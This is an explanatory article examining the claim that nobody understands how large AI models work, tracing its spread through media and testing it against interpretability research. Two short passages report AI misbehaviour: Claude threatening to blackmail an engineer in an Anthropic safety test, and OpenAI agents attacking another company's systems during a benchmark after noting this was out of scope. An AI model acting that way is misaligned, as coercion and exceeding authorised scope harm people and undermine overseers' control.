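# "Nobody understands how these models work": a public argument about AI risk

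## What engineers write and what training produces

Since 2023, heads of AI companies, safety researchers, journalists and legislators have said that the people who build large AI models do not understand how those models work, and many have given this as a reason to worry about AI. The claim is mostly about large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. These are neural networks that developers train first to predict the next piece of text and then to act as assistants or agents.

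The claim has a strong wording and a weak one. The strong one is that nobody understands how the models work. Dario Amodei, who runs Claude's developer, Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that people outside the field are often alarmed to learn that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". In November 2026, *Time* magazine used much the same words in the headline of an article by Jacob Tsimerman, *We Don’t Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help*. Tsimerman holds a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics.

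The weaker version of the claim is that nobody can fully explain why a model produced a given output. Amodei makes this claim too. When a model summarises a financial document, he writes, nobody can say precisely why it chose one word over another, or why it made a mistake where it is usually accurate. In their Axios column *Behind the Curtain*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) also kept to the weaker version, writing that AI's creators can't fully control it "because they don't fully understand it".

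The word "fully" makes the claim much weaker. Hardly anyone could deny that nobody fully understands these models, since people can know a great deal about a system without being able to explain all of it. Without "fully", the claim is false if taken literally, because engineers wrote a good part of what makes a model and understand that part well. A speaker can therefore assert the strong version in public and retreat to the weak one when questioned, and a critic can refute the strong version and act as if that also refuted the weak one.

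### What people write

Programmers usually make a computer do something by writing down the steps, but for some tasks, such as writing good English, nobody knows the steps. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI ID a Cat?* (2025) gives the example of recognising cats in photographs. A programmer would have to find the quality that countless cats share, against every background and from every camera angle, and put it into code. No programmer ever found it. Computers recognise cats today because programmers wrote software that adjusts a neural network until it fits millions of examples.

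Engineers decide four things about a language model. They write the architecture, which is the layout of the model's calculations. It is essentially a stack of matrices (grids of numbers), and most language models use some variant of the transformer, a design from 2017. Engineers also write the training objective, a formula that scores the network's output. In the first and longest phase of training, the score measures how well the network predicted the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Engineers then write the training procedure, which uses gradient descent, a method from calculus, to change the numbers in the matrices so that the score improves. Finally, they choose the training data.

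Gyges argues in *Do we understand how neural networks work?* that people are guaranteed to understand these ingredients, because someone had to write each of them down before training could begin. This is true of the architecture and the procedure, but less so of the data and the objective. Developers choose and filter their sources, but no one has read the trillions of words the model is trained on. In later training, a second neural network sometimes scores the answers, so part of the objective is something nobody wrote.

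The code that engineers write can be very short. In February 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published a program that trains a small language model and then runs it, in 200 lines of Python with no outside libraries. Karpathy writes in *microgpt* that those lines contain the dataset of documents, the code that cuts text into tokens, the network, the training loop and the rest of what the algorithm needs, and that "everything else is just efficiency." A patient reader who knows some calculus can follow every line. The finished model has 4,192 parameters, according to Julio's *Demystifying AI*, and none of their final values appears in the code.

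### One neuron, one training step

Training sets a model's parameters, or weights, which are numbers that then stay fixed while people use the model. A single artificial neuron is enough to show where these numbers come from.

Take a neuron with two inputs, 2 and 3. It has a weight for each input, 0.4 and −0.1, and a third parameter, the bias, of 0.2. The neuron multiplies each input by its weight and adds the bias:

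(2 × 0.4) + (3 × −0.1) + 0.2 = 0.7

Many networks then replace a negative total with zero. This total is positive, so the output is 0.7.

Suppose the right answer for these inputs was 1. The output is 0.3 too low, and a common measure of error squares the difference, giving 0.09. The training step computes, for each parameter, the rate at which the error would change if that parameter moved a little. For the first weight, calculus gives twice the difference times the input, or 2 × (0.7 − 1) × 2 = −1.2. The minus sign means that raising the weight would lower the error, so the training step raises it by a small fraction of the rate's size. An engineer picks this fraction in advance. If it is 0.01, the weight goes from 0.4 to 0.412. The other two parameters move by the same rule.

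| Parameter | Before | Slope of the error | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First weight | 0.4 | −1.2 | 0.412 |
| Second weight | −0.1 | −1.8 | −0.082 |
| Bias | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.206 |

With the new values the same inputs give 0.784, and the error falls from 0.09 to about 0.047.

The second example has inputs 1 and 1 and a right answer of 0. The neuron gives 0.536, which is too high, so the same rule lowers the first weight to about 0.401. That is close to its starting value, but both examples have now affected it. A person chose the error formula, the fraction and the examples, but not the value 0.401. The only certain explanation of what that number stands for is how training produced it.

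Training a language model repeats this on a very large scale. The model outputs a probability for every possible next token, and the error is large when the actual next token got a low probability. The training procedure then uses calculus to work backward through all the layers and adjust each parameter individually. Developers have no idea how to choose good parameter values in advance, as Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains, so they start from random ones and run the procedure through trillions of predictions.

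The 0.7 in the example is an activation, a temporary value that the network computes while it processes a particular input. New inputs produce new activations, but they don't change parameters such as the 0.4, which were set during training.

### The size of the result

Companies often keep the size of their best models secret, but some developers publish theirs. Arcee AI and two partner companies described one such model in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters, roughly 95 million times as many as Karpathy's toy. A person reading one parameter a second, nonstop, would need more than 12,000 years to read them all. The first phase of the model's training used 17 trillion tokens.

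The model uses only 13 billion of its parameters for any one token, because its design sends each token through a few specialised parts of the network and skips the rest. In principle, somebody could write out the roughly 13 billion multiplications that led to one word of Trinity's output. The list would be complete, but almost nobody would accept it as an explanation. What counts as an explanation depends on the level at which a person wants to understand the model.

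Gyges agrees with the familiar remark that a language model is "just statistics", but he compares it to saying that rivers are just water, which tells him almost nothing about any given river. Training has extracted a huge number of interconnected statistics from the text, and nobody knew beforehand what they would be. Together they make up a learned algorithm, a procedure for turning a question into an answer that no person wrote. Gyges can ask a model for a poem about bees and get one. He knows that poems and bees were in the data, but he can't say what in the matrices produces the poem.

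People in the field often compare developing these models to gardening. Amodei quotes his co-founder Chris Olah, who says that these systems are "grown more than they are built", and compares what developers control to water, sunlight and a trellis. Alex Mallen, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, told VandeHei and Allen that compared with ordinary software, "you're sort of growing it". The comparison is fair in that developers don't decide the details themselves, but it understates how much they can see, since no gardener can read the state of every cell in a plant.

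### Deep Blue

People decided the details of Deep Blue, the IBM chess machine that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997. It looked ahead through possible moves and scored the positions it reached by adding up values for patterns on the board. Its builders counted 8,150 parameters they could set in this scoring system and about 8,000 patterns the chips could detect (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001, *Deep Blue*).

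They work through one example, the table for rooks on files (a file is a column of the board). To find the right entry, the machine checks five things:

- whether an enemy pawn stands on the file
- how well the enemy blocks or guards it
- whether the machine's own side has a pawn there
- how many of its rooks are not stuck behind their own pawns
- how close the file is to the centre

There are 192 possible combinations for each side. Each entry holds a basic value for the formation and two adjustments for the safety of the enemy king. Anyone who knows the scheme can translate any entry into English. For example, an entry might say that one rook on a central file, with no pawns in the way and a safe path to the far end of the board, is worth a certain number of points.

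Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares contrast Deep Blue with language models in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that Deep Blue's engineers could have explained exactly what every number in the program meant, including those it generated while running, and could have predicted with some confidence what changing a number would do.

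By their own account, Deep Blue's builders set most of the values by hand, but they found 8,000 features an "embarrassment of riches" and hard to tune. They wrote a tool to find features whose weights seemed to make little difference, and redesigned several of them, including rooks on files. A second tool adjusted the weights for pawn shelter automatically and showed that the team's hand-chosen values were systematically too low. So the builders knew what a number referred to, but not always what it should be or how much it mattered. They also couldn't have followed the full search behind a single move, because at the machine's average speed in the match, a three-minute search covered more than 20 billion positions. In that sense, the weak wording of the claim also fits Deep Blue.

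The remaining difference is the order of events. A person decided that pawn shelter mattered, defined it, and gave it a place in the machine before anyone, or any tool, looked for the right number. People also designed the overall procedure and could describe it from start to finish. With a language model, the numbers come first, and if a number or group of numbers has a meaning that a person could put into words, somebody has to discover it afterwards.

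Interpretability research tries to make such discoveries. Yudkowsky and Soares note that researchers mostly study activations, because it is easier to work out what a model is computing at a given moment than why its parameters make it do so. Researchers have learned not to expect one neuron to stand for one idea. Anthropic's *Interpretability info sheet* compares neurons to letters of the alphabet, which seldom mean anything alone but carry meaning in combination. A pattern of activations that matches a concept a person can recognise, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, is called a feature. Researchers have found millions of features in commercial models, though these are probably a small share of the total.

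### Two kinds of black box

People on all sides call these models black boxes, but they mean two different things by it. *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain* (Henry, 2026), a blog post by an amateur researcher, describes a university event where both meanings came up. Barak Shoshany, a physicist, asked the audience which groups of experts fully understand how modern AI works. The answer slide read, "AIs are black boxes; no one fully understands how they actually work!" Henry was due to give a talk the same day arguing that AI is not a black box, but he kept quiet during the quiz because he agreed that nobody fully understands it.

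He dealt with this by distinguishing two senses of the term. A customer who uses a model over the internet can observe only the text they send and the text they get back. For that customer, the model is a black box because the company has denied access to its parameters. Someone who holds the parameters can read every number, record every activation, and switch off parts of the network to see what changes. Quanta Magazine compares this to having a perfect map of someone's brain and an electrode on every neuron, but adds that all the numbers still "don't add up to an explanation" and are little use for predicting how the model will answer a new prompt.

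Henry would reserve "black box" for systems whose insides people aren't allowed to examine. Biologists have had the complete wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans*'s 302 neurons since the 1980s and still argue about what the wiring does, he points out, yet nobody calls the worm a black box. He is probably losing the argument over usage. Most people who use the phrase in arguments about AI risk, including Shoshany, mean that even the builders, with full access, can't make sense of what they see.

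The remedy depends on which meaning a speaker has in mind. A company can solve the problem of access at any time by publishing its model's parameters or giving them to an inspector. Arcee published the parameters of Trinity Large, and anyone with enough disk space can now download all 400 billion of them. The download doesn't include an explanation of what the parameters do, and Arcee doesn't have one.

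## How the claim spread from 2017 to 2026

Journalists were writing that nobody understands AI years before most people had heard of language models. Will Knight's 2017 article in *MIT Technology Review*, *The Dark Secret at the Heart of AI*, had the subtitle "No one really knows how the most advanced algorithms do what they do ..." One of Knight's examples was Deep Patient, a program that researchers at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York had trained on the records of about 700,000 people. It predicted disease in new patients very well and even seemed to anticipate schizophrenia, which is notoriously hard for doctors to predict. The project's leader, Joel Dudley, didn't know how this was possible. Big Medium, a website that recommended the article, highlighted the passage in which he wonders about it. Knight argued that nobody should rely on deep learning for diagnoses or million-dollar trades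 until its creators could understand it better.

The article also circulated under a stronger title, *There's a big problem with AI: even its creators can't explain how it works* (2017), which referred to AI in general rather than "the most advanced algorithms". Knight wrote in it, "We've never before built machines that operate in ways their creators don't understand," and many others later made similar claims. Amodei called the lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology" in 2025, and VandeHei and Allen opened their 2026 column by saying that no companies in history had set up whole divisions to understand their own products.

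In December 2017, researchers were already disputing whether this is new. Ali Rahimi, a machine learning researcher, compared machine learning to alchemy while accepting a prize at NIPS, the field's main conference. *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), which he wrote with Benjamin Recht, explained that the comparison referred to the growing gap between the field's practical successes and its understanding of its own techniques, and wasn't meant as an insult. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, took it as one, but his main complaint was that Rahimi was wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun replied that in the history of technology, people have almost always built the thing first and found the theory later.

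LeCun's history is sound, but it only partly answers Knight. Steam engines pumped water for about a century before anyone had a theory of heat that explained them, but their builders knew what every valve was for. Rahimi was asking why training methods work in general, while Dudley wanted to know how one trained program recognised one disease. Someone could answer either question without getting closer to answering the other, and people who later repeated the claim seldom made clear which kind of ignorance they meant.

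In June 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI ruin* listed reasons to expect that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone (Yudkowsky, 2022). One reason, in the version published by his research institute, MIRI, is that nobody has any idea what is going on inside the "giant inscrutable matrices". He wrote that researchers can draw interesting graphs of where a model directs its attention and still not know whether it was planning to kill them. The next item on the list adds that even if people could read the matrices and found such a plan in a moderately capable system, they still wouldn't know how to build a highly capable system without one. Yudkowsky therefore saw opacity as one obstacle among many, and didn't think removing it would make AI safe.

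### Spring 2023

The claim reached a mass audience in the spring of 2023. On 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The open letter describes a race to build digital minds that "no one – not even their creators – can understand, predict, or reliably control." It has no footnote for this claim, though it has footnotes for some others, such as the claim that AI systems are becoming competitive with humans at general tasks. More than 27,000 people had signed the letter by early May, and more than 31,000 have signed it since it was published.

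All About Industries, a trade site, covered the letter under the heading "AI black boxes that no one can control anymore", which left out the letter's qualifier "reliably". The site also reported that the signatories feared AI would soon get so good at optimising itself that nobody could understand it, but the letter is about systems that labs were already building.

The letter combines the claims that nobody can understand, predict or reliably control the models. That April, Sam Bowman, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, gave each claim its own heading and evidence in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023). According to the paper, developers often can't predict which specific skills a new model will have, and they have no reliable techniques for steering its behaviour. But they can predict some things very well. For example, OpenAI forecast a key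 measure of GPT-4's overall performance from small models that together used about 0.1% of the resources GPT-4 needed.

On understanding, Bowman wrote that experts "are not yet able to interpret the inner workings" of the models. He then spelled out what he meant. As of early 2023, no technique could show in a satisfactory way what knowledge, reasoning or goals a model was using when it produced an output. Researchers did have some coarse tools, which could test for a few specific kinds of information, such as whether a model's treatment of colour words matched human colour perception. Bowman gave several reasons for the difficulty:

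- A model has hundreds of billions of connections, so any precise explanation of its behaviour would be too complex for a person to follow.
- Methods that seemed to give insight had often turned out to be severely misleading.
- A model's own account of its reasoning doesn't reliably match the process it used.

Bowman presented all eight of his points as views reasonably widely shared among the researchers developing these models. Unlike most later versions of the claim, his has a date and specifies both what isn't understood and what would count as understanding it, so readers can check whether it is still true.

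### Pichai's black box

On 16 April 2023, the CBS programme *60 Minutes* broadcast an interview with Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, transcribed in CBS News' *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?* The correspondent, Scott Pelley, was discussing skills that AI systems pick up unexpectedly, such as a Google model's ability in Bengali. Pichai said that everyone in the field calls "an aspect of this" a black box. "You don't fully understand," he said, and you "can't quite tell" why the model said something or got it wrong. He added, "We have some ideas, and our ability to understand this gets better over time."

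That statement is heavily qualified. Pichai called only an aspect of the technology a black box, and he said people don't fully understand it but have some ideas, which are improving. Pelley dropped the first qualification within seconds, replying "You don't fully understand how it works" and asking how Google could have "turned it loose on society". Pichai said "Yeah", and answered that he didn't think people fully understand how a human mind works either.

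Within a day or so, the exchange was a news story of its own:

- Fox News' *Google CEO admits people 'don't fully understand' how artificial intelligence works* also went out as Koberg (2023), in *Google CEO admits he, experts 'don't fully understand' how AI works*.
- TheBlaze's *Google CEO admits he doesn't 'fully understand' how his AI works* made it more personal.
- In *Fortune*, the headline on Daniel (2023), in *Google CEO Sundar Pichai says 'hallucination problems' still plague A.I. tech*, ended with "and he doesn't know why".
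- HotHardware's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai Issues Dire Warning Over Rapid Rise Of AI* put the claim in the text, as a statement that Google doesn't fully understand how the technology works.

| Outlet | Pichai's qualifications in the headline | In the article |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fox News | "Fully" only | All of them, with one sentence garbled |
| TheBlaze | "Fully" only | All of them |
| *Fortune* (Daniel) | None | All of them |
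| HotHardware | Headline on another subject | "We have some ideas" and the improvement are missing |

The articles were mostly fairer than their headlines, and three of them, read in full, reported nearly everything Pichai said. *Fortune*'s headline was the most misleading because it joined two separate answers, one about hallucinations (confident false statements by chatbots) and one about the black box. Pichai had said that hallucinations were "expected" and that nobody in the field had solved them, which is different from having no idea why they happen.

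### Altman in Geneva

On 30 May 2024, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, spoke by video link to a United Nations summit in Geneva. His interviewer, Nicholas Thompson, who runs *The Atlantic*, reminded him that he had once said he would worry less about AI if people could understand exactly what was happening inside it, and asked whether he had solved this problem. "We certainly have not solved interpretability," Altman said, according to the machine-made transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Sam Altman (remote) and Nick Thompson (in-person)* (2024). He said he was excited about some of the research, but that it was nowhere near finished.

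Thompson then asked whether this was a reason to stop releasing more powerful models. Altman replied that nobody understands Thompson's brain neuron by neuron either, yet people know he can follow rules and can ask him to explain his thinking. He said there are other ways to understand a system, and that the behaviour of OpenAI's systems was "extremely well characterized".

Futurism's *Sam Altman Admits That OpenAI Doesn't Actually Understand How Its AI Works* (2024) reported that Altman "was stumped" when asked how his language models work. According to the transcript, nobody asked him that. Thompson asked whether he had solved interpretability, and Altman said no and explained why he thought the models were safe to release anyway. Futurism took the quotation from the *Observer*, as did the *Inquirer*, whose *Sam Altman admits OpenAI doesn't understand how AI works* reported that he gave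 no satisfactory answer when asked how "GPT" works.

Altman argued that a company can make up for not understanding a model's insides by testing its behaviour thoroughly. This was the part of his answer that most deserved a challenge, but the headlines left it out. VandeHei and Allen report that in July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be solving a coding benchmark attacked another company's systems. One agent had written in its reasoning that this was outside the intended scope, and that they should continue. These models were later and more capable than the ones Altman was describing, but OpenAI plainly had not characterised their behaviour well enough.

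### "Grown, not built"

In April 2025 Pelley interviewed Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, on *60 Minutes*. Hassabis often finds his systems surprising. In CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*, he says that his researchers have theories about what a system will be able to do and try to build those abilities into its architecture. But he says of what it learns from the data, "We don't program that in." This accurately describes training, and it doesn't imply that nobody can understand the result.

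Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless list Hassabis with Altman and Amodei as chief executives who have acknowledged that the field doesn't understand current AI. They may have had a different interview in mind. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, they answer "No" and quote Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, who in 2024 thought it "quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work". Gao is a better witness than any of the executives because he did some of the early work on reading models' internals and knows first-hand how much that work can reveal.

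Hassabis was making the same point as a slogan that had become popular by then, that AI is "grown, not built". The slogan shortens Chris Olah's remark that AI systems are grown more than they are built. Amodei wrote in his 2025 essay that Olah was fond of saying this, so Olah had probably been using it in conversation well before then. The slogan leaves out "more than", as did Yudkowsky and Soares when they called a chapter of their 2025 book "Grown, Not Crafted". Without those words, a listener could reasonably conclude that engineers design almost nothing in these systems.

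### From Axios to *The New York Times*

One of the strongest versions of the claim appeared in June 2025, in an Axios column by VandeHei and Allen about "the scariest AI reality". They began with what they called an "indisputable truth", that the companies building large language models "don't know exactly why or how they work." The word "exactly" makes that sentence defensible, but they dropped it in the next one, writing that the companies "don't know why their machines do what they do".

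The body of the column is milder. VandeHei and Allen write that engineers know what they are setting in motion and which data they use, but that "even the experts can't explain exactly why it chooses to say anything in particular". They also mention an Axios story from two years earlier, in which their colleague Scott Rosenberg reported that developers can't *always* explain or predict their systems' behaviour.

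VandeHei and Allen's account of one safety test shows how quickly the claim can lose its qualifiers. Anthropic gave its model Claude a set of fictional emails, and Claude threatened to blackmail an engineer over an affair. VandeHei and Allen write that Anthropic was unsure why and "can't fully explain" the action. Two sentences later, they write that the company "doesn't know why its machine went rogue and malicious."

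The column also uses an answer from ChatGPT as evidence, which is an odd choice. VandeHei and Allen asked it to explain the problem, and its answer described the process by which a model decides on a response as "largely opaque". The answer also included two quotations attributed to OpenAI, but the column doesn't name the documents they came from. Language models can make up quotations and sources. In 2023, Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, recommended five books to *60 Minutes*, and none of them existed. Bowman had also warned that models' explanations can be systematically misleading, and if the column is right about how little anyone understands these systems, that is another reason not to rely on one as a source. VandeHei and Allen do add that a person at OpenAI confirmed the answer's accuracy, but they could have quoted that person instead, which would have been better evidence.

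The claim doesn't always get stronger as people repeat it. By September 2026 VandeHei and Allen had switched to the weaker wording, and they reported that every frontier lab had a team working on the problem. But they also used a new quotation from Altman, who had written that "no one fully understands the consequences of this". That remark is about AI's effects on the world, and someone who knew every detail of how a model works could still agree with it.

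In 2026, *The New York Times* published its own version under the headline *We Don't Really Know How A.I. Works. That's a Problem*. The headline is very close to the subtitle of Knight's 2017 article, in which the ignorance only "could be" a problem. The *Times* article begins with Deep Blue, and the passage that OODA Loop reproduced includes the claim that "everyone knew what it was doing". That slightly overstates how well Deep Blue was understood, as its builders' account of tuning it shows.

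Like Knight's article, the *Times* article uses a medical example. If a model that works on biological data diagnoses breast cancer but can't explain itself in words, a doctor might ask a language model to interpret it. The article gives two reasons not to trust the interpretation. Research from Apple and Arizona State University found that models often explain themselves inconsistently or invent explanations. And Been Kim, who leads an interpretability team at Google, argues that language models use words that look like ours but belong to a different conceptual framework, so "white blood cells" might not mean to the model what it means to the doctor. This worry is more specific than the headline suggests, and more useful, because a doctor can learn from it what not to rely on.

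Academic writing has changed much less. *Understanding Large Language Models* (July 2026) describes "limited understanding" of how the models arrive at their solutions. According to the paper, researchers have partial explanations, but only of processes simpler than the models' most impressive abilities. Bowman could have written much the same in 2023, though researchers had fewer partial explanations then.

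### Why people believe it

The claim is persuasive partly because of who makes it. Lawyers give extra weight to a statement that harms the person making it, on the theory that people seldom say such things unless they are true. A chief executive would normally want customers to think that the company understands its own product. Headline writers know this, and Fox News, TheBlaze, Futurism and the *Inquirer* all chose the verb "admits". But Pichai mentioned the black box as something that "all of us in the field" talk about, and he didn't sound as if he were confessing.

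The statement also doesn't obviously harm the speaker. It does invite the question of why the company releases the product at all, which both Pelley and Thompson asked. But a technology that its own inventors don't understand also sounds powerful, and that can help to sell it. Amodei has another reason to stress the problem, because Anthropic researches it and he wants the field to do more. VandeHei and Allen noticed that he calls the lack of understanding a serious risk to humanity while his company keeps boasting of more powerful models.

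Agreement among rival companies is a better reason to believe the claim. A company that could fully explain its models would have a large advantage with hospitals, banks and regulators, and good reason to announce it, but none has. This supports the weak version of the claim, that nobody can fully explain what a model does. It is little evidence for the strong version, because a company that understood half of what goes on in its models could not make that announcement either.

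The number of articles is weaker evidence than it seems, because a reader who finds the claim in four places may be relying on the same person each time. Futurism and the *Inquirer* based their 2024 stories on one sentence Altman said in Geneva, and VandeHei and Allen quoted it in 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares also rely on a 2024 acknowledgment by Altman.

### What researchers expected in 2023

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of published AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The survey included a question about whether users of typical state-of-the-art systems in 2028 would be able to know the "true reasons" for a system's choices, meaning that the AI would correctly explain its internal decision-making in a way humans can understand. Of the 912 people who answered, only 20% gave this better than even odds. The median answer was "unlikely",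 defined as a 10 to 40% chance. But the median respondent gave an even chance that at least some leading systems in 2043 could be trusted to explain their actions accurately.

These figures are often the closest thing to a poll on the claim, but respondents answered a different question. It was about explanations that the AI itself gives to users, who may have no access to the model's parameters. A developer might learn a model's true reasons by studying its activations even if the model couldn't report them. The answers are also forecasts from 2023, made before much of the work that now lets researchers explain parts of a model, so they are better evidence of expectations then than of knowledge now. Only 15% of the people contacted took part. According to the survey paper, AI experts have no special skill at forecasting, and small changes in wording can shift their answers a great deal.

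In the same survey, AI Impacts asked 671 respondents how far people's concerns about future risks from AI are due to misunderstandings of AI research. About 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely", while 16% chose "not much" or "hardly at all". A researcher can, without contradiction, doubt that AI systems will be able to explain themselves by 2028 and also think that the public is drawing the wrong conclusions about what researchers know.

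## What "understand" can mean, and why experts disagree

Whether the claim is true depends on what the speaker means by "understand". A person may want to know at least five things about a model, and its builders know some of them far better than others.

| What a person may want to know | Is it true that the builders don't know? |
| --- | --- |
| How people made the model | False |
| What task they trained it for | False |
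| Which algorithm it learned | True of the whole algorithm, false of some parts |
| Why it gave one particular output | True of a full explanation, otherwise a matter of degree |
| What it will do next | A matter of degree |

The builders know how they made the model because they designed the training method. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) argues that researchers understand this method well enough to teach it to students and adapt it to new problems. They are less sure why it works as well as it does, which Ali Rahimi complained about in 2017.

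The builders also know what task they trained the model for, which helps predict some of its behavior. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes a prediction that researchers derived from the training objective alone. A network that learned by predicting text should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where that ought to make no difference. GPT-4 did. When researchers asked it to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if the answer was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. When it decoded messages in a simple cipher, it got 51% right if the message was a likely sentence and 13% if it was an unlikely string of words. Researchers could predict this pattern without looking inside GPT-4, but the training objective doesn't explain how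 GPT-4 counts.

Most researchers who make the claim are referring to the learned algorithm. No one has written out the whole algorithm of any large language model, though researchers understand the pieces they have recovered from some.

An explanation of a single output can be shallow or deep. Gyges knows that the model's poem about bees was in trochaic hexameter because the request asked for it. This explains the metre but not the choice of words. Each word depends on every word of the request, the earlier words of the poem, a small random factor and all the model's parameters, which is more than anyone can hold in mind at once.

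People can predict a model's answer without understanding why it gives that answer. Anyone who has the parameters can run the model beforehand with the same random numbers and see the answer. Users also get better at predicting models through experience, for example by noticing that polite requests tend to work better. But nobody can work out which poem a model will write by reading its training code.

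### Marr's levels and a chess program

The neuroscientist David Marr, whose main book came out in 1982, proposed that scientists study any system that processes information at three levels. The computational level is the problem the system solves. The algorithmic level is the procedure it uses and how it represents information. The implementation level is the physical parts or software that carry out the procedure. Ku and colleagues illustrate the first two levels with birds. All flying birds must obey the laws of aerodynamics, but some species flap and others soar.

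*We Don't Understand Neural Networks at the Algorithmic Level*, a June 2026 blog post by Alon Zakai, gives a clearer example, a chess program written by hand. Zakai is a software engineer at Google with a doctorate in neural computation. At the computational level, the program picks moves that should win the game. At the implementation level, it is code running on a processor. At the algorithmic level, which lies between these two, the program could work in many ways. It might look positions up in a memorised list, or calculate ahead and score the results by counting three points for a knight and five for a rook, or do some of each.

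Suppose someone has bet money on beating this program. They know that it plays chess, and they could unplug the computer in front of them. To win fairly, they need to know something else, such as how many moves ahead the program looks.

Suppose the chess program looks three moves ahead, counting both sides' moves, and then adds up the pieces. The opponent leaves a pawn where the program's queen can take it. The program calculates taking the pawn, a quiet reply, and one more move of its own. That sequence leaves it a pawn up, so it takes the pawn. But the quiet reply cuts off the queen's escape, and on the fourth move the opponent captures the queen. A program that looked one move further would have left the pawn alone.

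The opponent could discover the program's depth by studying the code or by setting traps of different lengths to see which ones work. Zakai notes that real chess programs don't stop at one fixed depth, because they calculate further when they have time, but anyone can still measure their average depth. The depth follows from the code, but a person can own the code for years without knowing the depth.

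### Finding the depth of a neural network

With a hand-written program, the author at least knows how far it looks ahead. With a neural network, nobody chose.

Leela Chess Zero is the strongest chess engine built around a neural network. In normal play, the network guides a search procedure, written by people, that works through future moves. The network also plays well without that search, when it takes in a position and produces a probability for every legal move in a single pass. Researchers wanted to know how it does this. It might recognise familiar patterns, or it might have learned to look ahead.

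The chess network does look ahead, at least on difficult puzzles. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) trained a probe, a small program that reads information out of a network's activations. The probe predicted the best move two turns later with 92% accuracy from the activations for the current position. This shows only that the activations contain the information, so to test whether the network uses it, they also altered the activations on the square where that later move would land. The change had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of current move.

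In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) then asked how far ahead the network looks. Cruz found traces of moves up to the seventh, again counting both sides, although the probe was seldom right about the seventh. The network also considered more than one line of play. When Cruz interfered with the squares that mattered to one line, it often switched to the other.

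But how far ahead the network looked varied. The fifth move strongly affected its choice if the opponent's fourth move had captured the piece that made the third, but hardly mattered if the fifth move itself captured the piece that had just moved. A programmer would be unlikely to write a rule like that into a chess program, and it would be harder for an opponent to exploit than a rule that always stops at three moves.

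Knowing that the network looks ahead isn't enough to predict its move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would have played if it had stopped at each of its 15 layers. They found 8,648 puzzles, nearly half of them ending in checkmate, in which it had the right move at some middle layer but a different one at the end. (It solved 23,601 puzzles that met the same criteria.) The look-ahead was working normally, but most of the solutions required a sacrifice, and the late layers favoured safer moves. When the researchers pushed the activations away from safe play, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had been getting wrong. A researcher who knew only about the look-ahead would have expected it to solve them without that change. So a person can understand a large part of a learned algorithm and still be wrong about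 why the network gave a particular output.

This network has about 109 million parameters and only plays chess, where there is usually no dispute about whether a move was good. Language models are thousands of times larger and do many different things, and people can often dispute whether their answers are good.

### The case that people do understand

Some experts think the claim is wrong. Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) call it "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst" in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, a preprint from Radboud University. In the full title, they accuse the claim's proponents of "mysterianism", originally the view that humans can never understand the human mind. They think this view makes no sense for machines that people built, whatever its merits for minds.

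Guest and colleagues first argue that people know the structure of these networks because they designed it. They add that people also know what the networks are for and what mathematical task they were given, which is to match certain inputs to certain outputs. They then ask what understanding is supposed to be missing.

Guest and colleagues don't accept that models have too many neurons to understand. Each neuron does much the same calculation as logistic regression, a standard formula that statisticians use to turn a weighted sum into a probability. Experts understand that formula, and Guest and colleagues see no reason why they should stop understanding it when there are hundreds or thousands of copies. They also ask whether "mechanistic understanding" isn't just understanding the units.

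They also deny that surprising behaviour is a sign of ignorance. All computational systems, "from pendulums to databases", do things that people can't predict or control. A double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, swings so erratically that nobody can say where it will be in a minute. But physicists know the equations that govern it, and their inability to predict its motion isn't reported as a failure to understand pendulums.

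Guest and colleagues do concede one gap, which is that people don't understand the data a network stores in compressed form. In their view, the network can only provide correlations. They compare it to a library that someone has digitised and made searchable, where the documents are worth studying but the search software isn't.

Finally, Guest and colleagues say that "understanding" isn't a technical term here, and that companies have taken over the word to make their products sound mysterious. Nobody will ever find thoughts among a network's numbers, any more than they would by looking at brain cells. Guest and colleagues consider the gap between thoughts and these physical or numerical parts impossible to bridge in principle, so it can't count as something engineers have failed to find out.

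Much of this is right. They correctly describe what people know about networks, which headlines such as "nobody knows how AI works" ignore. The comparison with pendulums also refutes a lazy version of the claim, in which any surprising output proves that nobody understands the model. But the first argument applies only to the parts that people designed, which don't include the final parameter values.

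### What one neuron can't do

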